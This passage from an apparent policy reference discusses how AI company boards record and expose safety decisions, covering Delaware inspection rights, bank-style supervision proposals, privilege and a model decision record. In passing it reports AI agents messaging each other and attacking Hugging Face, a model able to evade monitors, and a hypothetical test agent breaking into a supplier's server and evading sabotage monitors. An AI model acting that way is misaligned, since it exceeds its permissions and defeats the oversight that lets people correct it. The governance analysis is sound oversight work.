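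Tom's Guide reported in autumn 2026 that the FTC had opened an inquiry into the whole AI industry (*OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). It is not public whether the agency has asked for any minutes.

Two senators have requested documents from OpenAI in response to the Hugging Face breach, but press accounts of their letters mention no request for minutes or board packs. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported that Josh Hawley wrote to Altman on 9 September with 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October. He wanted records of how OpenAI handles AI that behaves unexpectedly, including its policies and procedures. *Was verschweigt OpenAI?*, from wallstreet-online, reported that Richard Blumenthal separately requested documents by 24 September, including some about OpenAI's work with outside reviewers.

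A letter from a senator is only a request. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas if they have the votes, but a company can negotiate for months about what to hand over. In August, House members asked OpenAI for internal incident logs by the 24th and received only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI responded publicly to the senators by saying it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

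That report and METR's independent assessment leave a gap concerning the board. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, mainly studying what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the researchers did not determine when OpenAI became aware of the unauthorised behaviour or review the company's own investigation. They therefore could not establish when the directors knew. Hawley's question about why testing continued could help establish this if he also asked who had approved it.

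### Stockholders and litigants

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law is unusual in naming board papers explicitly. A stockholder with a proper purpose can inspect minutes of board and committee meetings, and materials that directors received in connection with actions they took. Delaware added this list to the law in March 2025. The list might not cover a paper that directors received but took no action on, such as a briefing on a security incident. A stockholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must also show a credible basis for suspecting it, so the power is of little use for routine checks.

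After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, stockholders used section 220 to obtain board documents and then sued the directors. In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), a Delaware judge let the main claim proceed, partly because the documents showed that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not regularly discuss it. The case settled for $237.5 million. A supervisor who read the board's agendas could have noticed before either crash that safety was not a regular item.

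Section 220 is less useful at OpenAI because of the company's structure. Investors own stock in OpenAI Group, so they can ask for the Group's minutes, but the Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation, which has no stockholders. Investors might get only the committee papers that the Group's directors had received. Anthropic's stockholders can request its board's minutes more directly, though probably not those of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. xAI began as a Nevada company, outside Delaware's law. If OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, far more people will be able to buy a share and make a demand.

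Once a lawsuit starts, discovery can reach well beyond board minutes, as it did when Musk's lawyers obtained Sutskever's memo. But litigants look for evidence that helps their own side, and a case can end without a verdict on how the board behaved, as Musk's did. Judges can also keep sensitive documents sealed, so the public may learn little even from a successful demand.

### The voluntary promises

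On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The committee could matter most at companies that don't already have one for AI safety, because it would produce agendas, papers and minutes on the subject. No official would gain a right to read them, but the auditor might, depending on the terms of the engagement. Financial auditors routinely read board minutes, so it would be ordinary for an AI auditor to ask for them. If a company refused, the auditor could say so in the report.

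Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Even if kept in full, that promise would not give evaluators access to board minutes, because most employees can't read them.

OpenAI's first agreements fall short of employee-like access. On 16 November it signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of the access in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The description lists model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with researchers and engineers, but not board papers or access to directors.

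In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

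Apollo's terms also limit what it can publish. It cannot use information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose a researcher told Apollo that the committee had never seen an important test result. Apollo would struggle to establish this independently without the board pack, so it could not publish the claim unless OpenAI confirmed it. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

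Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

The companies have also wanted a say over what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and publications. It kept a right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.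 A supervisor would have less need to publish, because she could act on what she read.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) identify three things that bank supervisors have and embedded evaluators lack: pay that does not come from the firm, known steps for escalating a concern, and the power to stop something. They propose paying the evaluators from a pooled fund. An evaluator's concern would go to a named executive, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Evaluators could also halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability.

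This would let the evaluators warn the board but not read its minutes. It would still be useful, because the directors could no longer say that nobody had told them, and the date of the warning would be on record. Rosenbacke and colleagues think contracts could come before legislation. They point out that before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their clearing house examine them and suspend or expel those that failed. Companies can get out of a contract more easily than they can avoid a statute, though, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the arrangement would eventually need a law.

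### Proposals for a supervisor

Proposals for compulsory oversight predate this year's incidents. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested standards, registration and reporting for advanced models, with a supervisory authority that could request information, investigate on site and require audits.

Wills goes further, proposing a law that would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The supervisor would start with regular reports, then ask for more if something worried her. The access Wills proposes would let her do almost everything that bank examiners do with a board. A developer that refused to hand over its minutes would risk losing its permission to train.

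In his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision should be used only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. He thinks advanced AI meets all three conditions. The evidence on bank boards leaves some doubt about whether supervision could work, at least for the part that deals with directors.

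Supervision can also be continuous or periodic. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. The argument for dedicated teams in AI is that the companies are complicated and can become dangerous quickly, including between releases. The agents at OpenAI exchanged messages from May and attacked Hugging Face in July, so an examiner who came every January would have missed all of it. A team that spoke to safety staff every fortnight would have had several chances to ask about the strange activity, although OpenAI's own engineers had not understood it. The team could read minutes and hold most interviews without working in OpenAI's offices.

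A supervisor's power to ask about the board depends on what the law regulates. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should apply to the company rather than to particular models. Their example covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A rule about models would not cover a company's secret decision to abolish an important internal check, because that decision would not immediately change the model. A rule about the company could require it to keep the check and show that the check works.

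Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the rules should require, but mention as possibilities a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent auditors for especially risky decisions. Their approach would therefore make it natural to ask for board papers, but someone would still have to draft the power to demand them. They recognise that a company might split its spending between subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They answer that this would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier, and that courts already know how to treat connected companies as one.

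*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is the closest to bank supervision. A team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks would examine each developer's safety practices, while other officials would test the models. Examiners would judge whether a company follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. To judge whether OpenAI follows its framework, they would need to know what the committee had approved. A statute should still name minutes and board packs, since a company's lawyers could otherwise argue that "safety practices" means only technical work.

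Developers' proposals are milder. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of them. The evaluator could judge whether a report was sound without knowing whether any director had read it.

### Trade secrets, politics and expertise

Companies would worry about leaks, because board papers can reveal an unreleased model, a planned acquisition or an unfixed security hole. Reuters reports that AI companies fear embedded evaluators could carry such secrets to rivals, and that they have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring them from working at two companies at once.

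Confidentiality is easier to enforce on officials than on private evaluators. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can already go to prison. Congress has also exempted bank examination reports from freedom-of-information requests, and it could do the same for an AI supervisor's reports. Board papers rarely contain a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or its code, so a thief would gain less from them than from the files that technical evaluators use. A supervisor could read the most sensitive papers at the company and take away only notes, though some risk of hacking would remain.

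Political abuse is harder to guard against. A government could use its access to punish a company for refusing a military contract or supporting an opposing candidate, and the minutes might show which directors had argued for that decision. Fixed terms for officials do not fully prevent this. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC, which Congress had designed to be independent of the president.

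ARI proposes limits on the power to stop a model. Only named senior officials could issue emergency orders, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. The court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was occurring or imminent. But a judge reviewing these orders would not normally see an official's decision to read a set of board minutes, or notice a damaging leak from them. The law would also have to restrict access to board papers, for example by limiting demands to safety and security, recording who read each paper and why, and letting a company challenge a demand before a judge.

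A company that can redact whatever it considers irrelevant can remove the passage the supervisor needs. An independent lawyer could check disputed redactions, though this would slow the review.

Politics can interfere even without a supervisor. ARI writes that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, companies are already subject to political discretion and have few published rules to appeal to. A good statute could protect them better, but a vague one would also give the same officials access to the companies' board minutes.

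The government also lacks people who understand the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect expertise to stay scarce even if money is plentiful. But part of the work needs only an examiner's ordinary skills. Someone who has never trained a model can see that directors received a paper the night before a vote, or that nobody answered a director's question. She would need a specialist to tell her that a summary of test results had left out a worrying result.

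Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier. Supervising them with teams as large as the Federal Reserve's in 2014 would take 75 to 200 people, which is manageable, and only some of them would work on boards. Because there are so few experts to choose from, many examiners would have worked for the companies they examined or would hope to, which would make capture a worse problem than it is in banking.

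### Legal privilege

A company's lawyers would probably also object that giving board papers to an agency could expose confidential legal advice to plaintiffs. Suppose the general counsel sends the safety committee a memo on whether the company's own framework allows it to release a model. The company can normally refuse to show the memo to an opponent in court because it is confidential legal advice. But if the company gives the memo to a government agency, most federal appeals courts treat that protection as lost against everyone else, so a plaintiff could then demand it.

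A careful company would therefore withhold such papers from a supervisor, or stop giving its directors legal advice in writing. Either would leave the supervisor with an incomplete record. She might learn that the committee approved a release "after receiving advice", but not whether the advice was a warning.

Congress dealt with this problem for banks in 2006. Under a provision now at 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a person who gives information to a banking agency in the course of supervision does not waive any privilege against third parties. If a bank shows an examiner its general counsel's memo, a shareholder who sues the bank has no better claim to the memo than before. This removes the main reason for refusing to share privileged papers voluntarily, but it does not settle whether an examiner can insist on seeing them, which banks and their supervisors have long disputed.

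The protection applies only to the kinds of agency the law lists. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in 2011, it was not on the list, and banks worried that they would lose privilege by cooperating with it. Congress added it in December 2012. A new AI supervisor would not be on the list either, so the law that created it should extend the protection to it. The European Commission isn't covered, because the list includes foreign banking authorities and the Commission's AI Office is not one.

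New York may be an accidental exception. The provision protects "any person" who submits information to a listed agency for any purpose in a supervisory or regulatory process, and the list includes state bank supervisors, one of which is New York's Department of Financial Services. An AI company could therefore argue that papers it sends the department under the RAISE Act keep their privilege. But Congress wrote the provision with banks in mind, and relying on that reading before a court accepts it would be risky.

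## What should directors have to record?

The right to read an AI company's minutes is of little use if they cover each decision in two lines. Most companies must keep minutes, but the law rarely specifies how detailed they must be.

### The duty to keep minutes

Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to record minutes of all proceedings at its directors' meetings and to keep them for at least ten years. Officers who fail to do so commit an offence and face a fine. Once the chair has signed the minutes, a court accepts them as evidence of the proceedings and presumes that the meeting was properly held unless someone proves otherwise. But the Act doesn't define "proceedings", so a company that records little more than its resolutions can plausibly claim to comply.

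Delaware, where OpenAI Group and Anthropic are incorporated, is no stricter about content. Its corporation law requires one officer to record directors' meetings in a book. The Delaware Code's *Form of records* (2021) allows that book to be electronic. Minutes there typically list the attendees, the subjects discussed and the board's resolutions. They may add a sentence or two about the discussion, usually without saying who said what.

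Delaware directors sometimes have a reason of their own to want fuller minutes. They can be personally liable if the board pays an unlawful dividend, but a director who opposed the payment can escape liability by having the dissent entered in the minutes.

Bank regulators ask for a fuller record. The OCC wants minutes to show abstentions as well as votes, the discussion of each important item, and anything the board must follow up on. An older OCC handbook for examiners says that a director with a conflict of interest in a transaction should explain how it would benefit them and then abstain from voting, and that the minutes should record the abstention.

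Stockholder-owned federal savings associations have a stricter rule. A director who attends a meeting is presumed to agree with its decisions unless the minutes record a dissent or abstention. A director can also file a written dissent before the meeting ends, or send one by registered mail within five days of receiving the minutes. An AI company could easily adopt a similar rule for its safety committee, so that directors with doubts would know they share responsibility for a decision if they stay silent.

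### Blue Bell's missing listeria reports

In 2015, ice cream contaminated with listeria killed three people in the United States. The manufacturer, Blue Bell Creameries, recalled all its products, shut down production at all its plants and laid off over a third of its workers, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

Jack Marchand, a stockholder, inspected the company's records and sued its directors in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. According to VanHofwegen's summary of the case, managers had received ten listeria reports in the year before the outbreak, and Marchand said the board minutes for that year contained no mention of them.

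Marchand relied on a 1996 Delaware decision, *Caremark*, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company and to oversee that system. Plaintiffs seldom win such claims because directors are liable only for sustained or systematic failures. A lower court dismissed Marchand's case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it.

At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and draws reasonable inferences in his favour. The judges therefore decided only that the records made it reasonable to infer that Blue Bell's directors had never discussed food safety. According to the main passages, quoted in Hunton's *Board Oversight of Privacy and Cybersecurity Risk*, management had given the board some favourable information about food safety but withheld important reports that "presented a much different picture", and the board's meetings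 were "devoid of any suggestion" of regular discussion of the subject.

Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the resulting rule that a court can infer directors did not act in good faith if a plaintiff can plausibly claim the board made no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical" to the business. The ruling concerned a company that made only ice cream, but a court could reasonably treat control over dangerous models as intrinsically critical to an AI company.

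In another case, *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the company had agreed that any documents it hadn't produced either did not exist or were privileged. The law firm Duane Morris explains that the judge drew inferences in the stockholder's favor from what the minutes left out. After these cases, a director who says the board discussed an issue but didn't record it may have trouble getting a claim dismissed.

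Winning at trial is much harder for the stockholder. The Blue Bell case went to trial in February 2026, the first oversight claim of this kind to do so. Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, said that monthly board meetings had produced detailed minutes and that managers could walk into his office with concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). If the minutes were detailed, the detail was about subjects other than food safety. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reported testimony that the company found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that its chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sold the products.

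The directors were still likely to win because bad faith is so hard to prove, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026). But few companies want to risk a trial. Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) reports that since 2019, oversight claims that survived dismissal have led to settlements of $111 million at the drug distributor Cencora and $190 million at Meta.

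### The 2025 change to section 220

Stockholders inspect records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, as Marchand did. Before 2025, they could sometimes get directors' emails too. Skadden's *This Isn’t Your Grandparents’ Books and Records Demand* (2021) explained that courts would consider allowing this if a board did its business informally by email, but not if the answers to the stockholder's questions were in the minutes and board packs.

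The March 2025 amendment made formal records more important. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a court hearing an inspection claim can normally order only the documents on a fixed list, which includes board and committee minutes. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) describes two exceptions. If the minutes do not exist, the court can order their "functional equivalent", which might be emails. For anything else, the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that specific records are necessary and essential.

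A board therefore risks exposing its messages if it keeps no minutes. If it does keep them, stockholders deciding whether to sue will usually judge it by its minutes and board packs. Directors who discussed a danger only by telephone may face the same inference as Blue Bell's directors.

The amendment also makes detailed minutes somewhat safer. A company can require that everything it hands over counts as part of any resulting complaint, so a judge deciding whether to dismiss the case can read the whole discussion, not just the sentences the plaintiff quotes.

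But the amendment rewards a company for having minutes, whatever their quality. The exception for missing minutes would not apply even if the minutes were only two lines long. Directors could argue by email and record almost nothing formally, with less risk than before that stockholders would get the emails. The law may therefore encourage boards to hold every meeting properly but write very little about it.

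The Delaware Supreme Court upheld other parts of the same legislation in February 2026, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026). Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* notes that the ruling did not address the changes to section 220.

Directors have much wider access than stockholders. Any director can examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to the job. To refuse, the company must prove that the purpose is improper. A director who doubts a summary of test results could use this right to ask for the full results. Kolter and Christiano only observe meetings of OpenAI Group's board, so the right probably does not entitle them to the Group's files.

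### The case for short minutes

A company lawyer may have an honest reason to advise short minutes. Suppose a director asks whether a new model could help someone attack a hospital. The head of safety says the risk is low but not zero, and the committee approves the release. If the minutes record this and such an attack happens two years later, plaintiffs will quote the exchange on the first page of their lawsuit. They may give much less attention to the hours the committee spent reducing the risk.

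Directors who expect detailed minutes to be reviewed will choose their words with a future judge in mind. They may read out prepared remarks, avoid naive questions and stick to a position because changing their minds would look weak. They may also have the real argument by phone the night before, and even detailed minutes of the meeting would not record it.

Detailed minutes can also be less accurate than they look. The secretary has to compress ten minutes of technical argument into two sentences and may not understand which parts were important. A short record is at least not presented as an account of the discussion.

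### The case for fuller minutes

Short minutes, like the invented bank's "after discussion", protect passive directors as well as careful ones. A director who objected but then went along with the majority will have no record of that objection.

A recorded question can create legal risk by showing that directors knew about a danger, but leaving questions out is also risky. Blue Bell's minutes hurt its directors because the minutes recorded no such questions. Lawyers who consider only the first risk will recommend minutes that are too short.

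Written records can also help a board defend its decision. The supermarket chain Market Basket dismissed its chief executive, Arthur Demoulas, who told the directors that there was "only one boss in the company". Mondaq's *There's Only One Boss* describes how the independent directors gave him a written "Issues List" in August 2024 covering budgets, capital spending, their access to managers, and succession. He resisted for months. In April 2025 they learned that his lieutenants were pressing employees to choose sides. They later suspended him while a former prosecutor investigated. They left one director out of the decision to suspend him because they feared that director might alert Demoulas.

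Demoulas claimed that the directors had acted in bad faith, but a Delaware judge upheld their decision in April 2026. Mondaq's *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance In CEO Removal* says that the court emphasised the board's process, including its long engagement with Demoulas and its documented concerns.

OpenAI's four directors also acted secretly against a chief executive they thought was resisting oversight, but nothing public shows that they first gave him a written list of problems and time to respond. Such a list might have made their decision easier to explain. It probably wouldn't have saved them, because Market Basket's directors had the support of stockholders with a majority of the votes, while OpenAI's directors faced an employee revolt and pressure from Microsoft.

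### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, provided an unusually good test of the claim that detailed records stop people speaking freely. The committee used to tape its meetings so that staff could write the minutes, and members believed that staff then recorded over the tapes. In October 1993 they learned that the Federal Reserve had kept typed transcripts going back to 1976. Under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed the following month to publish old transcripts after a five-year delay.

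The members had therefore spoken for years without expecting anyone to read their exact words, and afterwards they knew that anyone could. Transcripts exist for both periods, so researchers can compare the two.

The transcripts also show how much a list of votes leaves out. Ellen Meade's *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus* (2005) found that members officially dissented in about 7.5% of votes under chairman Alan Greenspan, but their rate of disagreement about interest rates in the discussion was around 30%.

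Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and coded whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's interest rate proposal. Members were less likely to voice disagreement after they learned about the transcripts. This supports the chilling claim, but other things changed around 1993. For example, if the economy was easier to assess in the mid-1990s, members may have had less to disagree about.

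In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) dealt with much of this problem by comparing how much new members and veterans changed after 1993. They reasoned that publicity should matter more to new members, who still had reputations to make, while changes in the economy should affect both groups. If new members went from five topics per meeting to seven, say, and veterans went from five to six, the researchers would attribute only one of the new members' two extra topics to publicity.

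To measure what members talked about, they had a computer sort the words in the transcripts into 40 topics. They analysed the discussion of the economy separately from the debate about what to do, because members can prepare for the discussion but have to respond to each other in the debate.

Publicity made new members cover more topics and refer more to data when they discussed the economy, which suggests that they prepared better. But it also made them conform more in the policy debate, where they joined in less, covered fewer topics and talked more like Greenspan.

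The researchers measured influence to test which effect was stronger. After 1993, the topics that new members raised had more effect on what colleagues, including Greenspan, talked about later. Hansen and colleagues took this as a sign that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. But more influence on discussion does not necessarily lead to better decisions, and the study does not show whether the committee set interest rates more wisely.

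An AI company's board would probably react less strongly to a confidential record, because its directors would not expect the public to read it. The committee's members had always known about the tape recorder, but in 1993 they learned that their words would be kept and published. The studies are therefore better evidence about the effects of publication than about the effects of record-keeping.

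Part-time directors with thick board packs could benefit a lot from better preparation, so a company should keep a full record of the papers, the written questions and the answers. It would gain less from recording who made each remark in the debate. De Nederlandsche Bank suggests holding one meeting to explore the facts and another to decide. That would suit this approach, because the company could keep light minutes of the first meeting and a full record of the second.

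### A minimum decision record

The form below is this reference's own synthesis of bank practice, Delaware law and the failures described earlier. No law requires it.

| Field | What it contains | Earlier problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Each paper's author and version, and when directors received it | Outside directors who did not hear about ChatGPT in advance; doubt about what the committee read before GPT-6 Astra's release |
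| Gaps and disagreement | What nobody has tested, and safety staff's objections in their own words | Astra's ability to evade monitors; the missing safety board review of GPT-4 Turbo |
| Questions and answers | Important questions, who answered, and answers still owed | The dispute over what Altman told directors about GPT-4 Turbo |
| Alternatives | Other options, including delay, and why directors rejected them | Anthropic's dropped pledge, if its directors saw only one proposal |
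| Conflicts | Each interest, who left the room, and what that person read or heard | Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund; Zilis's work for Musk; Christiano's government role |
| Votes | Each director's vote, with reasons for any dissent | The unexplained phrase "not consistently candid" |
| Conditions | What must happen, who is responsible, the deadline and the proof | The restart of OpenAI's cyber evaluations on 7 July |
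| Incidents | When each happened, when staff found it, and when directors and outsiders heard | The Medicare portal and Hugging Face |

A company could reserve the form for a few kinds of decisions: releasing a highly capable model, weakening a safety policy, restarting work it had paused for safety reasons, and dealing with a serious incident. It could also use the form when dismissing a chief executive, leaving out the fields that do not apply.

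Safety staff should write the field on gaps and disagreement themselves. Managers could add a reply but not edit the entry. Otherwise, a department head who cuts a ten-page memo to two pages could also cut the objection.

No field should be left blank. If there are no known gaps, the head of safety should have to write "none known" and sign it. An omission from ordinary minutes is ambiguous, but a signed statement that turns out to be false gives a supervisor something definite to ask about.

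The field on conflicts should record which papers a recused director received and which discussions he heard, as well as the recusal itself. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Declines To Apply Section 144 Safe Harbors* describes an August 2026 case about the sale of Whole Earth Brands to a company controlled by the father of Michael Franklin, Whole Earth's interim chief executive. Franklin recused himself from the sale, and stockholders read that he had taken no part in it. But the board had restored his access to confidential papers and let him attend a meeting where the committee handling the sale gave a report. The judge, still assuming the plaintiffs' facts to be true, found the statement to stockholders inconsistent with them. A record of Franklin's access to papers and discussions would have made the problem obvious.

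The secretary could send the draft to directors within three days of the meeting and give them five days to correct it, the same period the savings associations' rule allows for dissents. After that, nobody should be able to overwrite the record. Later corrections would be dated additions, so an examiner could see what the directors believed at the time.

Some of the earlier problems would not have appeared on this form. OpenAI could not have entered the Medicare access in June, because nobody there had recognised it. Sutskever's doubts about Altman would also have been missing while he was keeping them from other directors. An examiner would still need interviews to find either.

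### A release decision, recorded

Suppose a company called Lantern wants to release a model that works on long tasks without supervision. Its safety committee has five independent directors. The committee meets on 12 May, and the secretary completes this record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Papers | Management's 38-page safety report arrived on 8 May at 16:00. An outside evaluator's summary arrived on 11 May at 21:40, the night before the meeting. |
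| Gaps and disagreement | The monitor caught 352 of 400 planted sabotage attempts (88%), against 384 (96%) for the previous model. Nobody tested sessions longer than 8 hours, though customers could run them for 48. Two of nine safety reviewers oppose release until someone does. Their statement is attached. |
| Questions and answers | Ms Rao asked how many of the 48 missed attempts could have done serious damage. The head of safety said 11. Dr Okafor asked whether the pass mark had changed. The head of safety said that management had lowered it from 90% to 85% on 6 May, after seeing the result. |
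| Alternatives | Release without limits (management's proposal); wait three weeks for the longer test; release now with an 8-hour limit on sessions. |
| Conflicts | Ms Brandt owns shares in a likely customer. She received no papers and left before the discussion. |
| Votes | Three in favour of release with the limit. Dr Okafor voted against because management should not lower a pass mark without the committee's approval. |
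| Conditions | The head of engineering will enforce the 8-hour limit and send proof before release. The longer test is due by 5 June. Only the committee can lift the limit. |
| Incidents | On 2 April a test agent entered a supplier's server. Staff found out on 3 April, told the supplier on 20 April and told the committee on 12 May. |

Ordinary minutes might have said that the committee "considered the safety report and, after discussion, approved the release subject to conditions". Both versions would be accurate, but the longer one would be much more useful to a supervisor.

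She would probably start with the pass mark. The model failed the original test, and management lowered the pass mark two days before sending its report. There may have been a good reason, such as a flaw in how staff had chosen the original figure. She would ask for the emails from early May and ask whether management had lowered a pass mark before.

She would then ask about the supplier's server. The committee heard about it 39 days after staff did and 22 days after the supplier did. Lantern may have had no rule about reporting incidents to directors, or it may have had one that nobody followed. She could not tell which from the record, but she would know which dates to ask about.

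The conditions are easy to check. Lantern's systems should show that the limit was working on the day of release, and the committee's next papers should include the longer test. If that test found that the monitor catches only 71% of sabotage attempts after 24 hours, the directors would have good evidence that the limit was sensible. If they lifted it anyway, the record would show who voted to lift it and what they knew.

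The record could also hurt the three directors who voted for release. If a customer's agent did serious damage within the first 8 hours, a plaintiff would point out that the committee knew about 11 dangerous misses. The directors could answer that they had read the evidence, questioned it and limited the release. Under Delaware's rules, that would be a much stronger defense than no evidence that they had discussed the danger. It might not persuade a jury in a customer's home state, where different law could apply to the company itself.

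A well-recorded decision can still be wrong. Dr Okafor may have been the only director who judged the risk correctly, or she may have been too cautious. A supervisor should use the record to judge whether the committee was informed and independent, and should be slow to punish directors for a carefully considered decision that turned out badly.

### Minutes, a confidential record or sealed recordings

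A company could put this information in its ordinary minutes or in a separate document that only a supervisor can demand. Or it could record meetings and seal the recordings until a serious incident.

| | Fuller minutes | Confidential record | Sealed recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read or hear it | Directors, stockholders with a proper purpose, parties to lawsuits | Directors and the supervisor | Investigators, after a serious incident |
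| New law needed | No | Yes | Yes, to keep litigants out |
| Main cost | More legal risk | A second record, and a supervisor to read it | More guarded speech, and no use before harm |
| Easiest way to game it | Stock phrases about challenge | Flattering entries written for the supervisor | Deciding by phone before the meeting |

Fuller minutes are the simplest choice, since a board could adopt them at its next meeting. The staff time would be modest. If a company made 20 such decisions a year and each record took two working days, the work would take 40 days, about a fifth of one employee's year. The larger drawback is legal risk, because stockholders and litigants may be able to obtain the minutes. Lawyers would therefore want to edit them, and each edit could remove something a supervisor needs, so the company should have to keep the secretary's first draft.

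Safety staff and directors would write more plainly if the record were confidential. But the company could not guarantee that on its own, because a court could still order it to produce the record in a lawsuit. Congress would have to protect the record by law, much as it protects what banks tell their supervisors. There is also no AI supervisor yet to read the record.

A board with two records might claim vigorous debate in the confidential record for the supervisor and report a smooth approval in the minutes. To make this harder, the minutes should at least contain the votes, conflicts and conditions, and both records should refer to the same papers. A false entry would then have to be consistent with documents that other people wrote.

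A confidential record also has few readers. If the supervisor is too busy or too friendly to challenge it, no stockholder or journalist can notice the problem. An independent inspector could reduce this risk by checking a random sample of records each year.

Sealed recordings would capture the most detail, including tone, interruptions and unanswered questions. Aviation has a similar system. Cockpit recorders tape the pilots, and American investigators listen after an accident but cannot legally publish the audio. Pilots accept this partly because most recordings are never played.

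Directors might accept a recording on similar terms, but the Federal Reserve studies give some reason to worry about what they would say while being recorded. A sealed recording is less private than the tapes that members thought staff had erased, but more private than the transcripts that they knew the public would read. Neither study can show how people behave when they think there is only a small chance that anyone will listen.

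Companies could also argue about what counts as a serious incident. OpenAI's staff noticed its agents' messages in May but did not see their significance. A company that controlled the definition would also have an interest in keeping it narrow. An outside official should therefore decide when to unseal a recording, using a definition set in advance. An independent custodian should hold the files so that nobody can delete them, and because a year of a safety committee's conversations would be very valuable to a rival or a foreign government.

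Directors could defeat any of these designs by making their decisions outside the recorded meetings. Recordings give them the most reason to do so, since they capture every careless word. A short written record of reasons gives them less, and because it must state questions, alternatives and conditions, even directors who decided everything by phone would have to write an explanation that an examiner could test. A safety committee could start with fuller minutes for its few most important decisions, then move the most sensitive fields to a confidential record if Congress creates a supervisor to read them. Sealed recordings would be worth trying first with a committee that volunteers, to compare how many questions directors ask in the months before and after recording starts.
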